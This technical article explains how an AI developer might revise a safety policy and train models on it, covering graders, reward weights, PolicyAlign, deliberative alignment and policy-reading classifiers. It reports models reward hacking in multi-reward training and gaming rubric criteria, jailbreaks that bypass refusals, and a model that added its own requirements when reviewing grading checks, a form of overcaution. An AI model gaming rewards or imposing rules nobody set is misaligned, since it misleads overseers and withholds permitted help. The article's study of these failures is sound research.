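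The editor writes an equivalent version of the new rule, preferably with the exception in a different place, and asks colleagues to confirm that the meaning has not changed. The grader then judges the same answers with both versions, repeating the judgments several times with the new rule's original wording to provide a baseline.

Weng and colleagues give a formula for how many answers are needed. With a baseline of 5%, about 185 answers give an 80% chance of detecting an excess of five percentage points. Detecting an excess of three points takes about 477 answers. Running the original three times and the rewrite once on each answer would therefore take about 740 grader requests for the larger effect and about 1,900 for the smaller one.

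Layout can matter as much as wording. On one dataset in Asgari and colleagues' study, a grader passed 41% of acceptable answers when it judged ten checks separately and an answer had to meet them all. It passed 75% when it read the same checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict. They attribute the difference to the overall verdict, which lets the grader pass an answer despite one borderline fault. An editor who turns a list into prose should test the result like any other rewrite.

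If rewording a rule without changing its meaning changes the grader's verdicts, the editor can look for a clearer phrasing or average the grader's scores over several versions. Kim and colleagues averaged the scores from their original and reversed scales. This brought the scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons but doubled the number of grader requests.

A grader can pass both other checks and still be wrong if it applies "safe alternative" consistently but in a different sense from the company's. To detect this, people have to label a gold set of answers under the revised text. The answers should be new because the editor may have tuned the grader's prompt to the old ones.

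Tests of an edited rule should also cover subjects that played no part in writing the edit. In one case that Asgari and colleagues describe, a revised set of checks changed no verdicts on the labeled reports used to approve it, but on reports about other systems it cut the share of correct reports that passed from 96% to 71%. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows that rubric edits that pass a benchmark can still shift a grader's judgments outside it, and that models trained on those judgments inherit the shift.

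The editor should record both the share of good answers that pass and the share of bad answers that fail, because a single accuracy figure can make a useless rule look accurate. In the Microsoft study by Asgari and colleagues, one set of checks failed almost every flawed report but passed only 6% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set in which 90% of reports were flawed, but 52% on a balanced set.

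Both rates need to be measured on enough answers to be reliable. If the grader passes 90 of 100 good answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The answers also need to include examples of rare faults, and Asgari and colleagues recommend at least two examples of each.

The good answers also have to be tested against all the criteria together, because error rates that look acceptable on each criterion can add up. If an answer must meet ten criteria and the grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each, only about 60% of good answers will pass all ten, assuming the errors are independent.

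A language model cannot replace the people who label this set. Asgari and colleagues asked Claude Opus to review a person's checks for gaps and ambiguities. After four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%, mostly because Opus added its own requirements. In another trial, a model tried to repair a faulty set of checks by writing test reports and deciding which should pass. The grader's verdicts matched the model's decisions on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, but the checks still failed 94% of correct reports. One revision based on 36 labeled reports raised the share of correct reports that passed to more than 80%.

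## When an old reward model pulls against a new rule

An old reward model can cancel the effect of an edited rule, even if a grader applies the rule correctly. In Mu and colleagues' design, training raises the sum of the rule-based score and the reward model's score, and the reward model still scores answers by the policy its raters used.

### How much the rule has to count

Suppose the old reward model scores the old behavior higher than the new one by $D$ on average. The grader gives answers that comply with the new rule an average score of $a$ and other answers an average of $b$, and the reward multiplies the grader's score by a weight $w$. The new behavior gains $w(a-b)$ from the rule and loses $D$ from the old reward model, so it earns the higher total only if

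$$w(a-b) > D$$

With $D = 0.6$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the weight must exceed $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$.

A weaker grader separates the two kinds of answer less clearly and needs a larger weight. If its average scores for them are 0.7 and 0.3, the weight must exceed 1.5, and if they are 0.6 and 0.4, it must exceed 3. If the averages are equal, no weight is large enough. A larger weight also magnifies the grader's mistakes. At a weight of 3, a refusal with a useless addition can gain almost three points if the grader scores the addition as a safe alternative.

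Mu and colleagues measured how grader size affects the combined reward. With their smallest grader, the combined reward scored a worse answer higher than the ideal one in 33% of comparisons for allowed requests, compared with 1.5% with the largest. For hard refusals, the figures were 5.2% and 0.3%. Models trained with smaller graders also refused more of the requests they should have answered.

The condition uses averages, so a weight that meets it can still fail on particular prompts. If the old reward model favors bare refusals by 0.2 on some malware requests and by 1.4 on others, a weight of 0.8 reverses that preference in the first group but not the second. Reversing it in both would require a weight above 1.75.

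A weight that suits one reward model also doesn't carry over to another, because their scores have different scales. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran three public reward models on the same test, and one model's scores had a standard deviation about six times another's. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) gives this difference in scale as one reason that combining a new reward with a reward model learned from earlier preferences takes careful tuning.

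### OpenAI's runs with older reward models

The main experiment by Mu and colleagues hardly tested this conflict, because its reward model was trained only on helpfulness comparisons and gave similar scores to perfect refusals, faulty refusals and harmful answers. Two further experiments used reward models with stronger tendencies, one trained on outdated safety data and the other on the repaired human safety data, which still made models over-cautious.

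These runs trained a medium-sized model, far smaller than the one in the main experiment. The table shows how often the model's hard refusals had the ideal style, and its F1 score, which combines safety with not over-refusing.

| Data behind the reward model | Rule-based reward | Ideal refusal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and outdated safety data | No | 0.0% | 87.7 |
| Helpfulness and outdated safety data | Yes | 75.2% | 94.2 |
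| Helpfulness and human safety data | No | 93.8% | 85.7 |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | Yes | 83.5% | 93.9 |
| Helpfulness data only | Yes | 76.7% | 94.1 |

With the outdated reward model alone, the desired style never appeared. Adding the rules brought both figures to about the level of the run whose reward model had no safety data, so in this case the rules almost completely overrode the old signal.

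Adding the rules to the over-cautious reward model cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of refusals with ideal style from 93.8% to 83.5%. The human data had taught style very well, and training with the combined reward undid some of that.

The paper's appendix also lists safety and over-refusal separately, but the two column headings appear to be swapped for some rows. As printed, the model trained on human safety data almost never over-refuses and often gives harmful answers, which is the opposite of what the paper's text describes. The 16-point improvement is in the column headed safety. But for the outdated-data rows, the headings match the text, which reports that over-refusals fell by 10%. A swap would not affect F1, which is the same whichever rate is which, or refusal style, which has its own column.

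These results give some support to the argument that editing rules is enough, but they cover only two old reward models, and the paper doesn't report how strongly either one conflicted with the new rules. The grader that supplied the reward also scored the results, so if it misread a rule, the same mistake could have affected both training and evaluation.

### Refitting the weights or setting them by hand

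Refitting the weights is the remedy that takes the least work. The target is a lead of one point, so refitting would give a weight of about 2 in the example above, where the minimum is 0.75. Refitting can only correct for conflicts that show up in the synthetic answers it uses. If the old reward model strongly favors a kind of answer missing from that set, the company won't find out until training or later.

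The rankings used to fit the weights have to come from the new policy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) show what can happen otherwise. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in a weighted sum. To find starting weights, they had three open models each rank answers with the constitution as a guide. The fit to Gemma 3 12B's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it, because the rankings favored it. Similarly, a company that fitted its weights to old comparison pairs would be fitting them to the old policy.

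The error was at least visible, since each criterion had its own weight that could be changed, unlike in an ordinary reward model. When Gaebler and colleagues changed the faulty criterion's weight to a penalty, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text that were not in the training data. In another test, the team added gender bias to preference labels. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned much of that bias, while those trained with the weighted criteria learned little. However, the team trained its models on the best-scoring answers from a fixed collection, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit a reward than reinforcement learning does.

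Hand-set weights are riskier. In the simplest version that Mu and colleagues tried, an ideal answer scored 1 and an acceptable answer with flaws of style scored 1/3, so even a perfect grader could score the ideal style only two thirds of a point higher. With the grader from the example, the gap shrinks to 0.53, which is less than the 0.6-point advantage that the old reward model gives the old style. This may explain why so few hard refusals had the ideal style in that run. Multiplying the values by ten helped, but also increased over-refusals.

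Large weights also override judgments the company wants to keep. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after added reward signals weakened an existing one that had limited flattery.

### Changing how the scores combine

Research on training with several rewards suggests that there may be no right weight. A safe alternative is harder to write than a bare refusal because it has to suit the request, while the same refusal fits every request. If only half of the model's attempts at an alternative succeed, the model receives the rule's reward half as often, and the weight in the example has to exceed 1.5 instead of 0.75.

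Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied this imbalance on math problems in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for correct answers and for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When they trained it on the plain sum of the two rewards, it gave bare guesses about nine tokens long. It found a correct answer within four attempts on 22% of problems, compared with 63% when they rewarded only correctness.

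Changing the weights did not reliably help. In another test, the second reward was deliberately flawed and favored negative numbers as answers. With 90% of the weight on correctness, Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of its accuracy, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer almost every problem with a negative number. The team traces part of the problem to GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same prompt and rescales their scores. If none of the answers in a group is correct, only the other reward distinguishes them, and rescaling magnifies that difference to full size, however small the reward's weight. The same could happen with a revised policy if the model writes no safe alternative for a prompt, because the old reward model alone would then determine which answers training reinforces.

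One remedy is to adjust the weight given to each reward during training. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B for accuracy, format and length. With equal weights, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 in five training steps while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. Their method gives more weight to whichever reward is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 61% with this method, compared with 38% with fixed equal weights. They leave safety training to future work.

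Li, Woo and colleagues instead make one reward a condition for the other. In a policy revision, the old reward model's score $r$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, would count only to the extent that the grader's score $g$ shows compliance with the new rule:

$$R = g\,\frac{1+\lambda r}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the old score can add. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same grader as before, a refusal with an alternative earns 0.45 even if the old reward model gives it the lowest possible score, while a bare refusal earns 0.1 even if the old model gives it the highest. In the brevity test, this design restored Qwen3-4B's success rate to 58% and still made answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone. Its drawback for a safety policy is that it assumes one reward matters most, but a policy contains many rules.

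Other written criteria can also outweigh a new rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical consultation model that learned to earn points for advice nobody had asked for while missing the decision that mattered. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Grouping the same criteria so that an answer had to meet them together recovered a third of the lost quality.

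A company could also ignore the old reward model on the affected prompts. Mu and colleagues tried this by using only the rule-based reward on all safety-related prompts, including allowed requests on sensitive topics. F1 fell slightly, from 94.1 to 92.7, the share of ideal refusals was nearly unchanged at 74.4%, and over-refusals rose a little. But they switched off a helpfulness reward model, which had no outdated safety labels in its training data and probably helped on allowed requests. Switching off an outdated reward model might hurt performance less, especially if the company did so only on requests that the model must refuse.

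### Reward models that read the rules

The company can remove the conflict by re-scoring the affected comparison pairs and training a new reward model on them. If this works, the new reward model gives higher scores to refusals with safe alternatives and $D$ becomes negative, so the rule no longer has to outweigh an opposing score difference. The company then has to refit the weights, because the new reward model's scores may have a different scale.

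Another option is to use a reward model that takes the rules as input, so that revising them changes the model's input rather than its training data. Yu and colleagues built one with 8 billion parameters, called RewardAnything. They trained it on about 4,000 examples covering 150 written principles, such as favoring concise language without jargon, and tested it on 50 others. It ordered pairs of answers correctly 81.9% of the time. Three ordinary reward models scored between 63% and 71%, and GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, scored 82.5%. The correct orderings came from a consensus of four language models, including GPT-4.1, although people checked them and discarded those they found invalid.

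The same team then tried something close to the malware revision. They wrote one principle that called for refusing harmful requests, rarely refusing safe ones, and replying gently with alternatives instead of refusing bluntly. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts, with RewardAnything as the only reward and no preference data. The trained model still refused most unsafe requests, but more of its refusals offered alternatives, and it refused slightly fewer safe requests than before. A version trained with an ordinary reward model did worse on both counts. The team did not edit the principle and train again, so the experiment shows that a written rule can steer training without new comparisons, but not how well the reward model follows a revision.

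Reward models of this kind have already been used in large-scale training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, describes using one to guide behavior on safety and on questions about the model's identity. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training a larger model in several rounds. NVIDIA looked for weaknesses after each round and could supply different principles in the next "without retraining the reward model itself", though the main model still needed training each time. When there are several principles, the reward model judges the answers by each one and then gives an overall score. Training uses only that overall score, so the other principles can still outweigh a new rule.

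A reward model that reads rules is also biased by its own training. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had language models choose between answers without any criteria, then gave them criteria that sometimes required the opposite choice. Accuracy was about 26% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 19% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the criteria conflicted with the original choice than when they didn't. Both are old models, and newer ones may do better. But a grader can still favor the old behavior after the rule changes, and no weight in a formula can offset that bias. Tests of such a reward model should include cases where the new rule contradicts the answer it would choose without any rule.

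### The old example answers

The example answers that the model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning can also pull against a new rule. If those examples were bare refusals, the model rarely writes anything else, and training can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model also makes the new behavior harder to train. Let $\Delta = w(a-b) - D$ be the new behavior's lead in total reward, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. Training to the theoretical optimum would multiply the starting odds of the new behavior against the old by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. A model that begins by offering an alternative in 2% of its refusals needs a lead of about $3.9\beta$ to offer one in half of them. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight in the example has to reach about 1.24, not 0.75.

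In the outdated-data runs by Mu and colleagues, the model learned from old safety examples before reinforcement learning with an old reward model. After the first stage, 6.7% of its hard refusals had the ideal style. Reinforcement learning with the old reward model alone reduced this to zero, and adding the rules raised it to 75.2%. In a run with the rules but no safety examples, the figure was 62%. These last two runs also used different reward models, so the comparison is loose, but outdated examples of refusals may be a better starting point than none.

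## Getting the new rule into the model's weights

Editing a reward doesn't affect users until the company trains the model on it. OpenAI's tests are consistent with this lag. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, scored six OpenAI models against a recent version of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, o3 on 80% and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Newer models are also better in other ways, but Guo and Wolfe expected part of the increase because the Model Spec had changed since the older models were trained.

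### Ways to retrain

The most thorough option is to rerun all of post-training from the pretrained model, with new example answers and a new reward. This removes everything the model learned from the old refusals, as long as the company also removes them from every dataset it reuses. But it is the most expensive option, and the policy may have entered training before post-training began. *Model Spec Midtraining* describes training a model on synthetic documents that explain its policy, before any fine-tuning on conversations. Two models with identical fine-tuning can then generalize to different values, depending on what the documents said. A company that used this method would have to go back to that earlier stage and rewrite any documents that explain why the model keeps its refusals brief.

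The company can instead continue training from the current model. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) gives a version of this designed to undo the effect of bad training data. Applied to a policy revision, it would train the model toward the new reward only on the set $A$ of affected prompts and hold it near its old behavior on all others:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\bigl[R_{\text{new}}(x,y)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x\notin A}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr] \le \epsilon$$

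Here $y$ is the model's answer, $p_\theta$ gives the retrained model's probabilities and $p_{\text{old}}$ the current model's. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The constant $\epsilon$ limits how much the model may change on prompts outside $A$. In the malware example, $A$ would contain requests for malware but not questions about antivirus software.

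A third option also starts from the current model but needs no reward. The company puts the new policy in the prompt of a copy of the model, then trains the original to answer as the copy does, but without the policy in its prompt.

A company may want a stopgap while any of this is under way. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes putting a small learned prefix in front of the user's text, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. But training the prefix requires a second model that already behaves as the company wants.

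### PolicyAlign

Wu and colleagues' PolicyAlign uses the third option. A strong language model, such as GPT-5.4, first reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it, varying the topic, severity and wording, so the company doesn't have to wait for real examples.

Many of these requests are useless for training because the model already handles them correctly. To find the useful ones, Wu and colleagues have the model answer each request $x$ twice, once without the policy ($y_S$) and once with it ($y_T$). They then compute

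$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_S \mid x) - \bar{\ell}_\theta(y_T \mid x)$$

where $\bar{\ell}_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token that the model, without the policy, assigns to an answer. Suppose that, on a malware request, the average is −0.2 for the bare refusal and −1.1 for the refusal with an alternative. The score is then 0.9, so the policy makes a large difference here. Where the policy changes nothing, the score is near zero.

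Training uses only the highest-scoring requests. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, resisted 88% of jailbreaks on one test when trained on these requests, compared with 74% when trained on requests chosen at random. On another test, it resisted 84%, compared with 72%.

In the last step, the model in training writes an answer $\hat{y}$ without seeing the policy. At every token, the method compares the model's probabilities for the next token with those of the policy-reading copy, which has the policy text $C$ in its prompt. Training reduces the sum of the differences:

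$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\hat{y}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat{y}_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot\mid x,C,\hat{y}_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

$L$ is the length of the answer, and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$. In the malware example, the model has just written "Sorry, I can't help with that." It assigns a 90% probability to stopping there and 10% to continuing. The copy, which reads the revised policy, assigns 20% to stopping and 80% to continuing. The penalty at this point is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.8)$, or about 1.15, and it falls to zero as the model's probabilities approach the copy's.

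This method avoids a problem with reinforcement learning, which cannot reinforce a safe alternative until the model happens to write one. It corrects the model at the token where the bare refusal would have ended, even if the model has never continued past that point.

The training runs were short. For general safety, Wu and colleagues used 50 steps of 128 answers each, with at most 512 tokens per answer, for a total of no more than 3.3 million tokens.

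### PolicyAlign against other ways of applying a policy

Wu and colleagues compared PolicyAlign with three other ways of applying the same written policy to three small open models. One put the policy in the prompt. Another trained the model on example answers that a language model wrote to fit the policy. The third used reinforcement learning with a reward model that takes the policy as input, so it is the closest of the three to editing a rule-based reward.

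In the table, "unsafe" is the average percentage of unsafe results on four tests, two with plain harmful requests and two with jailbreaks. "Answered" is the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model fully answered, so a low figure means over-refusal.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: unsafe | Answered | Qwen2.5 7B: unsafe | Answered | Qwen2.5 14B: unsafe | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
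| No policy | 19.3 | 92.0 | 31.5 | 94.4 | 23.9 | 96.4 |
| Policy in the prompt | 8.2 | 68.8 | 19.3 | 85.2 | 7.5 | 82.4 |
| Example answers | 5.6 | 73.2 | 8.0 | 81.6 | 3.6 | 80.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.6 | 79.4 | 7.5 | 82.0 | 3.5 | 86.2 |
| PolicyAlign | 4.7 | 90.0 | 7.0 | 88.8 | 3.0 | 90.4 |

All three training methods made the models safer than putting the policy in the prompt. Their safety scores were similar, with PolicyAlign at most one point ahead of reinforcement learning. PolicyAlign had a clearer advantage in reducing over-refusal. Qwen2.5-7B answered 88.8% of the harmless questions after PolicyAlign and 82.0% after reinforcement learning. Training on example answers also damaged other abilities, lowering the 7B model's score on a mathematics test from 53.4 to 40.4. After PolicyAlign, the score was 54.2.

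The averages are weak evidence of how well a model learns a rule it didn't already follow. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to only 2.2% and 0.6% of the plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks worked more than 60% of the time. So most of the improvement came from making existing refusals harder to bypass. The experiments on professional subjects come closer to testing a new rule. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5, and PolicyAlign lowered the 7B model's average from 3.9 to 2.1 on legal requests and from 4.3 to 2.2 on financial ones. The model still answered 99.3% of harmless financial questions, compared with 85.6% after training on example answers.

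Oddly, a model trained to imitate a copy of itself that reads the policy ended up much safer than the original model with the policy in its prompt (7.0% unsafe against 19.3%). This may be because the copy also improves. Its weights are a running average of the trained model's weights, although the original weights still make up about 60% of that average after 50 steps.

PolicyAlign has no separate check on what the copy writes. If the copy reads "safe alternative" too broadly and provides half of the malware, the model learns to do the same. Wu and colleagues assume that the policy is clear enough for the copy to follow, but acknowledge that real policies may be long, ambiguous or overlapping. They trained each model on a policy only once and leave revising the policy and retraining to future work.

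### Deliberative alignment

A model can also learn the text of the policy and recall it while reasoning about a request. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training its o-series reasoning models this way. In Constitutional AI, the written principles only determine the labels, so the model being trained never sees the text.

OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the part of the policy relevant to each conversation into the prompt and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. A reward model with access to the policy filtered these examples. OpenAI removed the policy text from the prompts and trained the model on the filtered examples, so the model learned both what the policy requires and how to reason about it. OpenAI then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from the same reward model. None of these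 steps required people to label or write answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, how to take payments for an adult website that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the question, recalls that the policy disallows help with evading the law, and replies only that it can't comply, as OpenAI's guidelines then required. The company's later move to safe completions would make this bare refusal out of date.

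After such a revision, a model trained this way still has the old text in its weights. It may reason carefully and still reach the wrong answer because it recalls a rule that the company has replaced. The announcement doesn't discuss revisions, but the procedure implies that OpenAI would generate new reasoning and answers with the revised text in the prompt, then repeat the supervised training and the reinforcement learning. It could restart from the helpful model produced in the first step, which had no safety training. This would avoid most of the old policy's influence without rerunning all of the training. It would still leave behavior inherited from the base model, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes some of the unsafe behavior of models trained this way to that source.

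The method becomes hard to manage if a company needs several policies at once, for example for different countries or ages. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, point out that $n$ optional policies can require $2^n$ separately trained models, or 256 models for eight policies. Revising a single policy doesn't cause this problem, because each new model replaces the last.

OpenAI has continued to use deliberative alignment in some form, including in the first stage of GPT-5's safety training. In March 2026, it still listed the approach among the techniques that help a model generalize as intended, but called such techniques "not a complete solution". In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI doesn't explain how the model learned its policies, only that reasoning allows it to follow the ones the company has set.

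How well the method works elsewhere is less clear. Jin, Wu and colleagues note in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* that open models typically lack the reasoning ability the method relies on. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) objects that the method has focused on general safety rules rather than the step-by-step procedures business agents must follow. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model to reason about principles in general, instead of any particular set, so that an operator can supply new ones at run time.

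### What further training erases

Continuing to train the current model can damage behavior the company wants to keep. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked similar. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks that contained no harmful data. Harmful requests succeeded 66.0% of the time after training on 5,000 math problems, 46.4% after programming exercises, and 6.2% after classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

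The team tested six methods from continual learning, which studies how to teach a model new things without losing old ones. The table shows the results after training on math.

| Protection during math training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Replay stored safety examples and match the old model's outputs on them | 0.5% | 22.0% |
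| Replay stored safety examples, with a brief unlearning step | 0.2% | 22.0% |
| Alter updates that would worsen results on stored examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| Penalize changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| Keep internal representations near the old model's | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| Merge the safety-trained and math-trained weights | 16.0% | 22.8% |

Methods that kept some of the old safety data worked best, and 250 stored examples were enough. But in a harder test, where harmful examples replaced a tenth of the math data, the model that replayed examples and matched old outputs refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 3.0% for the model that only kept its internal representations near the old ones.

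These methods protect all the old behavior alike, which is a problem when some of it has to change. If the 250 stored examples include bare refusals to malware requests, replaying them teaches the old policy again, and so does matching the old model's outputs on those requests. So the company has to replace the examples that the revision affects and replay only the rest. In their survey *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when preferences change, training has to reweight the old ones instead of treating them all as equally reusable. They also describe putting new behavior in separate modules, which limits forgetting but makes the model slightly slower to run.

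Some training examples damage a model's safety more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on different selections from the same 15,000 harmless examples. They ranked the examples by gradient, a measure of how strongly each one pushes the weights to change. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, compared with 12.7% after training on a random selection and 5.8% after training on examples near the median. Many of the damaging examples called for very short answers from a model that usually wrote long ones.

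This advice need not conflict with PolicyAlign, which selects the requests on which the model's behavior must change most. Bach and colleagues want the model to learn an unrelated task while its safety behavior stays the same, whereas a policy revision is meant to change that behavior. A company could use PolicyAlign to select the affected requests and avoid large-gradient examples in any other training it does at the same time. Nobody has tested that combination.

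Preventing damage to a model's safety matters because repairing it is unreliable. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), most methods of restoring safety had limited effect. In one case, the repair lowered Llama 3.1's average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8.

All of this evidence comes from small models, and training on math problems differs from training on a revised policy. Policy training consists largely of safety examples, so it may erode other refusals less. But it can also spread the new behavior too far. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows that behavior a model learns as correct in one setting can carry over to another where it is wrong. A model that learns to offer alternatives when asked for malware might start to do the same when asked for hate speech, where the company may still want it to simply refuse.

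### Adding a restriction and withdrawing one

The malware revision keeps the ban and changes how the model refuses. Other revisions add a ban or lift one, and these two changes may not be equally easy to train. No experiment described here added a rule to a model and later removed it, so the evidence on this is indirect.

Adding a restriction seems fairly easy, at least on small models, where 50 training steps made a large difference. Keeping the restriction within its intended limits is harder. PolicyAlign over-refused less than the other methods, but Qwen2.5-7B still fully answered about six fewer harmless questions in every hundred than before. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that most models over-refuse more as their safety improves, partly because they associate words such as "kill" with refusing. However, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe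 requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make it stricter for users flagged as high-risk. A company that has prepared such a setting can switch to it without another training run, as long as the setting covers the new restriction.

A company that withdraws one restriction wants the others to hold, and it wants the newly allowed answers to be good. Fine-tuning on a few thousand math problems can undo most of a model's refusals, but the loss is indiscriminate, so it isn't an easy way to lift a single ban. Bach and colleagues connect this loss to a theory that fine-tuning pulls models back toward their pretrained behavior, because pretraining used far more data than safety training did.

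OpenAI ran into this difficulty with a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, which would have allowed age-verified adults to have erotic conversations. The company announced it in October 2025 and postponed it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that engineers had found it harder than expected to make models trained to avoid sexual content produce it reliably. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, citing the Financial Times, also mentions problems with the training material. The plan faced ethical and commercial objections too, so the technical trouble may not have been the deciding reason for the postponement.

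In small-scale experiments, Pathmanathan and Huang found that a model can keep following a rule after it is withdrawn. They trained a second network that reads a list of policies and generates a small set of extra weights for the main model. Taking a policy off the list is supposed to withdraw it. When they removed the policy on sexual content, the model reasoned about that policy less often but still gave safe answers. Refusals on violence also largely remained. They attribute this to the base model's earlier safety training, which their method leaves in place.

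PolicyAlign would probably have the same problem if a company only deleted a clause. The copy that reads the policy starts with the same weights as the model in training, so it tends to refuse the same requests. If the new text doesn't mention the subject, the copy will probably refuse as before, the two answers will match, and the request will score near zero and drop out of the training set. The company would have to replace the ban with an explicit permission, such as "answer questions about car thieves' methods with a broad overview". It would also have to generate requests that the new policy allows, because PolicyAlign's first step produces only requests that violate the policy.

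## Models that read the policy each time they run

The case for editing rules is strongest when the policy is part of the model's input, because the model reads any change at the next request. The company doesn't have to relabel old comparison pairs, refit reward weights or wait for a training run, and it can restore the old text just as quickly if it dislikes the result. This assumes that the model bases its judgments on the policy it is given and not on what it learned earlier.

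Two kinds of model read the policy each time they run. A classifier receives a policy and a piece of content, such as a user's request or a chat model's answer, and returns a verdict. An assistant receives its own rules in a prompt and has to follow them while it talks to users.

The malware revision mostly affects the assistant. The revised policy still disallows malware, so a classifier that detects malware would give the same verdicts as before. It could at most flag refusals that lack a safe alternative, which the assistant would still have to write.

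Classifiers are better suited to changes in the content policy, but only when the change adds a ban. The classifier can then block answers that the assistant still gives. If the company lifts a ban, an assistant that has learned to refuse will keep refusing, so the classifier has no answer to let through.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of classifiers that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a developer supplies a policy and the content to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving its conclusion. The policy can also cover topics not usually considered safety issues. For example, a gaming forum could check for posts about cheating, and a review site could check for fake reviews.

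A conventional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy, so it has to infer the rules from what the examples in each class have in common. Changing the policy therefore requires new labels and retraining, much as it does for a reward model. OpenAI's internal system, Safety Reasoner, reads the policy instead. OpenAI says this lets it update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, but doesn't say how long an update takes. When the company launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

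OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which the model receives several policies at once, and an answer counts as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy. Safety Reasoner was correct 52.2% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 43.2%. The table compares gpt-oss-safeguard with gpt-oss, the general-purpose models that OpenAI trained further to make it.

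| Model size | gpt-oss | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller (20b) | 32.1% | 43.6% |
| Larger (120b) | 32.5% | 46.3% |

The scores look low partly because errors add up over several policies, as they do over several criteria. With ten policies, a score of 46.3% could mean about 93% accuracy on each, but OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were. A company that checks the same content against many rules should still expect frequent mistakes on at least one of them.

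OpenAI also tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a set of moderation examples it had released in 2022. One of its policies had changed since then, so it adapted that policy for the test, presumably to match the old labels. Both sizes of the model reached an F1 of 82.9%, slightly ahead of GPT-5 Thinking at 79.8%. Because the model reads the policy each time it runs, OpenAI could deal with outdated labels by changing the policy's text.

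OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be preferable for complex risks. Human labels therefore still have an advantage when a policy is stable enough to justify collecting them.

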